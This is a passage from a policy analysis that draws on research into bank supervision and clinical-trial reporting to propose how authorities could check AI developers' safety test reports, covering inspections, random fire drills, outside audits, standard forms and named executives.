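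It's hard to tell whether publicly naming sponsors has improved compliance. The share of trials without results has fallen since 2019, but late reports would have reduced it anyway. Every sponsor is on the public register, so there is no unnamed group for comparison. DeVito and colleagues wrote only that public audit of each sponsor "may help".

In March 2026, the FDA privately reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers to report missing results. It told the magazine Undark that automated emails were a better use of its resources than reviewing cases one by one, according to TranspariMED. Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, expects the emails to bring in hundreds of missing results and says similar reminders have worked in Europe. Christopher Morten, a law professor who had helped petition for fines, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive". TranspariMED,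 which had suggested the emails, plans to obtain the list of recipients and name those who still don't report.

The FDA emailed all the sponsors on the same day, so nobody will be able to separate the effect of the emails from whatever else changed in 2026. If it had emailed a random half first and the other half six months later, the difference between the two groups would have shown the effect of a reminder.

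Publicly correcting an error can hurt a bank. *Bank Financial Restatements and Market Discipline* (2018) found that share returns, deposits and loan growth slowed after banks reissued incorrect accounts. Investors and depositors evidently care about such errors, or about the problems they reveal, which gives a bank that finds an error a reason to hide it.

An AI authority could limit this risk by publishing only whether and when each report arrived. Larkfield, the invented developer, would then suffer for not filing but not for admitting that its A3 model had no safeguards result. A list of dates would also let journalists and campaigners do some of the checking that an understaffed authority can't.

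### What inspections change

Inspectors usually visit the banks that worry them most. If an inspected bank then reports more bad loans, the inspection may have uncovered them, or the bank may already have been in trouble. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) uses a setting that largely separates these two explanations.

The Bank of Italy inspects small mutual banks without warning. Each year it excludes banks that pass some standard tests. A computer ranks the rest, partly by region and date of last inspection, and inspectors work down the ranking until they run out of staff. From 2010 to 2017, they visited about 77 of 143 eligible banks in an average year. Because staff numbers largely determined how far they got, the uninspected banks make a good comparison group.

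Compared with uninspected banks, inspected banks raised the amount of loans they classified as bad by about 3.6% and the money they set aside for losses by 3.8%. The increases came within one quarter of the inspection, which suggests that the inspection caused them. The researchers concluded that banks tend to understate their losses unless somebody checks.

Inspectors can order a bank to reclassify a loan, so they caused part of this effect directly. But the banks also hired more staff to monitor risk, and their board members became more likely to leave. Total lending fell by about 2.3% and took seven quarters to recover, and all of the cuts were to struggling borrowers.

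The study has some weaknesses. The ranking formula is secret, and the researchers had no rankings for the uninspected banks. Supervisors also added about seven banks a year by hand, sometimes after a tip from a whistleblower. The study covers only small local lenders and their loans, not their data systems.

The ECB's work on commercial property loans covers large banks, but it gives weaker evidence about cause because supervisors chose the banks by risk. Palligkinis and colleagues compared 22 inspected banks and 15 that had only a desk-based review with 44 others. After an inspection, the money banks set aside, as a share of their bad property loans, rose by 12 to 15 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The average effect of a desk-based review was at most four points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only 17 of the 373 corrective measures that followed concerned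 reporting or data quality, which is another reason not to apply the result to data repairs.

The two studies also don't show how much surprise matters. Banks responded to both the unannounced Italian visits and the announced ECB ones, but neither study compared the same inspection with and without a warning. Still, an unannounced visit prevents a bank from tidying up beforehand, which is a good reason for fire drills.

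### Strict and lenient supervisors

A visit achieves less if the inspector is lenient. In the United States, state and federal supervisors take turns examining some banks on a fixed schedule, so these banks can't choose who examines them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2012) compared the two and found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors, and that banks reported more bad loans while under federal supervision. Because the schedule is fixed, these differences are unlikely to reflect the condition of the banks.

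*Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?* (Costello, Granja and Weber, 2019) measured the strictness of each state's supervisors by comparing their ratings of banks with federal supervisors' ratings of the same banks. Banks under stricter state supervisors were significantly more likely to correct reports they had already filed with regulators. The effect was strongest before economic downturns and for banks with riskier assets.

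Chicago Booth's *Would Stricter Regulators Prevent the Next Financial Crisis?* reports that the study covered commercial banks from 2001 to 2010. The effect became statistically significant in 2007, at the first signs of the housing crisis, and weakened after 2008, probably because lenient supervisors became stricter once the problem was obvious. A lenient AI authority might similarly wait until after an incident to question a developer closely.

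States with strict supervisors may differ from other states in ways the study could not fully measure. A correction also shows only that somebody caught an error, and the bank may not make fewer errors afterwards. But an AI authority would first need to catch errors, since it currently can't tell a complete report from one like Larkfield's.

### A fire drill for test results

Larkfield's quarterly table had 21 results, one of which was wrong. Suppose officials pick five results at random each quarter and ask for the underlying files by the next evening. They have a 24% chance of choosing the wrong one. If Larkfield makes one such mistake every quarter, the chance that they catch at least one within a year is:

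1 − (16 ÷ 21)⁴ = 66%

Larkfield would also have to keep its files in order all year, because it couldn't predict the selection. This may be worth more than the errors the officials find.

Authorities often lack the staff for full inspections, but inspecting AI developers may take relatively few people. The Bank of Italy sent five inspectors to an average mutual bank, and the ECB's property inspections lasted up to three months. At that rate, a team of five could inspect four companies a year, and 20 people could cover 15 companies, the most that the EU Code's drafters expected. AI developers are much larger than Italian mutual banks, so inspecting them would probably take more people than this. The harder problem may be finding inspectors who understand AI evaluations and don't already work for a developer.

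Software can reduce the work of supervision. *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik) studies a system at Brazil's central bank that helps supervisors decide where to intervene. After its alerts led supervisors to act, banks revealed inconsistencies in the credit risk they had reported and became more cautious with weak borrowers. Software like this needs data in a comparable form, which AI developers don't yet supply.

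### Outside auditors and who pays them

An auditor should have less reason than an employee to overlook an awkward result, but bank research suggests a supervisor may rely too much on the auditor's work. Gopalan, Imdieke and colleagues (2020), in *Reliance on External Assurance in Bank Monitoring*, studied a rule change that removed outside assurance of some banks' internal controls. Supervisors then spent longer examining those controls and lowered the banks' ratings. The banks also reported more doubtful loans during examinations, although borrowers were not missing more payments.

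The researchers concluded that supervisors had become stricter while the loans had stayed much the same. Outside assurance had therefore saved supervisors time, but some had probably trusted it too much. *Do Bank Regulation and Supervision Displace Bank Auditing?* (Ghosh, Jarva and Ryan, 2017) proposes that the reverse can also happen, with auditors making less effort at banks because they know supervisors are checking too.

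Illinois could run into both problems when its mandatory audits begin in 2028. The state might assume that the auditor has checked the test results, although the law doesn't require the auditor to repeat any tests. To prevent this, the law could require auditors to rerun a sample of evaluations and officials to check a few of the auditors' files each year.

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors state how much confidence each audit deserves, on a scale of four levels. The first level matches the best current practice, and labeling an audit as first-level would keep readers from mistaking it for proof. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on what the company tells the auditor. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and nobody yet has the methods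 for the third and fourth levels.

The usual objection to outside audits is that the developer pays for them. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the contract, and the developer can look for a more lenient auditor. Illinois bans payment that depends on the result, but the developer still hires the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a developer. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Developers could, for example, pay into a common fund that the authority uses to hire auditors and assign them. This would remove the main conflict of interest, though a badly run authority could still assign poor auditors.

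### An industry-funded standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body for AI. Such a body could recruit experts by paying more than many governments can, and could update its standards faster than a legislature can amend a law.

Industry funding can be acceptable. Large developers, for example, will help pay for New York's oversight office, which remains part of the state government. If payment is voluntary, a developer could threaten to stop paying when it dislikes a standard. A compulsory fee set by law would remove that threat. Developers would still have too much influence if their own employees wrote the standards.

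Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This design is stronger because the government, which is outside the industry, could reject a weak standard. It would address poor audits and incompatible reports, but a legislature would still have to give someone the power to inspect developers and penalise those that ignored the standards.

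### Forms, principles and the move to rules

A precise form specifies what a developer must send and makes omissions visible. If Larkfield had been required to enter a result for every test of every version, or choose a reason for having none, it would have had to disclose A3's missing safeguards test or make a false statement.

The clinical-trial record shows that lawmakers should first define precisely whom the duty covers, and that a fixed format alone isn't enough. TranspariMED calls the American law badly written because officials have to search each trial's files to establish whether the law applies, which slows enforcement. This is one reason estimates of missing results differ by eight percentage points. AI laws define coverage more precisely when they use computing power and revenue than when a duty depends on whether a developer has "substantially modified" a model.

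Fixed rules can also go out of date. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should mostly start with broad principles and make them more specific over time, because the risks are changing quickly, safety methods are young, and developers know more than regulators about what might work. Under these conditions, a regulator can judge whether a company's practice is adequate more easily than it can write a detailed rule. An early rule might also entrench a poor method and encourage developers to treat compliance as a formality.

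The argument depends on close oversight, since the same researchers accept that developers' interests differ from the public's. They therefore want governments to build expertise urgently. Without it, developers would judge for themselves whether they follow the principles. Many banks did this and thought they complied when their supervisors disagreed. The Basel Principles became more specific, but the ECB didn't quantify timeliness until 2024. AI developers release new models every few months, so an authority can't wait 11 years to be that specific.

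Schuett and colleagues accept that some requirements could be rules from the start, and the record of a test would suit this well. A law can require the shared record described earlier, including the test's settings and number of runs, without prescribing which test to use. The record's fields would stay useful when a test became too easy. A law that named a particular cyber test, such as the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range, could soon be out of date.

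Standard fields would probably help smaller developers, who could fill in a form instead of guessing how long a report the authority wants, but they would still have to pay for the testing. The American laws largely spare small developers this burden through a revenue threshold. The European rules have no such threshold, so a small company that trains a large model could face all the duties. Judging by the trial figures, small organisations would struggle most, and an authority could give them more help before penalising them.

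### A named executive

If one executive has to sign the report, the security team and the agents team can't each assume the other has checked it. The ECB's Guide asks banks for something similar. In medicine, *How to Get All Trials Reported* (Goldacre, 2015) proposed individual accountability alongside public audit and better data.

National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), a lawyers' guide to the trials law, lists common failings such as not tracking when trials end and poor coordination between sponsors, contractors and hospitals. These failings suggest why somebody has to be in charge, and the guide advises sponsors to name the responsible party in every contract. But the law already makes a particular company or researcher responsible for each trial, and many still don't report, so assigning responsibility evidently isn't enough without some consequence for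 failing to report.

The best evidence that consequences for a named executive improve compliance is indirect. After the Italian inspections, board members became more likely to leave, and Passalacqua and colleagues think that changes in governance helped change how banks lent. They did not test a rule that named an executive in advance, and some directors may have left for other reasons. The Basel Committee's examples of banks whose chief executives led the repairs are weaker evidence still, because the Committee selected successful projects.

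An executive who can lose their job over a false report may also prefer not to learn about problems. The executive should therefore have to sign a statement of specific facts, for example that the table lists every version in use and that they asked each team for missing results. A general statement that the company complies would be easier to sign without checking.

### Fewer and weightier demands

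A firm that faces 100 demands may start with the easy ones, as the ECB's backlog of measures suggests. A shorter list should leave more time for the difficult ones, but there is little direct evidence that it does.

In the property-loan study, inspected banks changed more than banks with desk-based reviews, even though they received an average of 13.5 measures each, compared with about five. The type of measure may have mattered more than the number. Palligkinis and colleagues found that 77% of the measures after inspections dealt with matters that directly affect the loan figures, such as the value of the property behind a loan. After desk-based reviews the share was 63%, and a larger share concerned governance and policy. The inspections were also more intrusive, so the study can't separate the effect of the measures from that of the visit.

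For AI developers, an important requirement would be to report a complete table of model versions and tests, with blanks where results are missing. An authority that received this table every quarter would not need a long description of the developer's safety culture. Developers may neglect subjects the authority doesn't ask about, so it could add one subject each year, chosen at short notice.

### How well the evidence carries over

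The confidence ratings below are judgements about whether each feature would improve AI developers' compliance. A low rating means the evidence is thin, and the feature may still be worth trying if it costs little.

| Feature | Best evidence | Confidence that it transfers to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and fire drills | Nearly random inspections in Italy (Passalacqua and colleagues); rotating supervisors and corrected reports in the United States (Costello and colleagues) | Fairly high for exposing errors; moderate for lasting repairs; low for the added value of surprise |
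| Certain and rising penalties | 41% of trials on time under a fine that nobody paid (DeVito and colleagues); the ECB's climate deadlines | Moderate for late or missing reports; low for poor ones |
| Standard form | Brazil's automated supervision (Degryse and colleagues); slow enforcement where the scope is unclear (TranspariMED) | Moderate for recording tests; low for prescribing them |
| Independent check | Stricter supervision after outside assurance ended (Gopalan and colleagues) | Moderate if auditors repeat some tests and the developer doesn't choose them; otherwise low |
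| Public naming | Fewer missing trial results since 2019, with no comparison group; market reaction to corrected bank accounts | Low to moderate, but cheap to try |
| Named executive | Changes on the boards of inspected Italian banks; selected Basel case studies | Low on its own; better alongside inspections |
| Fewer and weightier demands | The ECB's backlog; measures issued after property-loan inspections (Palligkinis and colleagues) | Low for cutting the number; moderate for choosing weightier ones |
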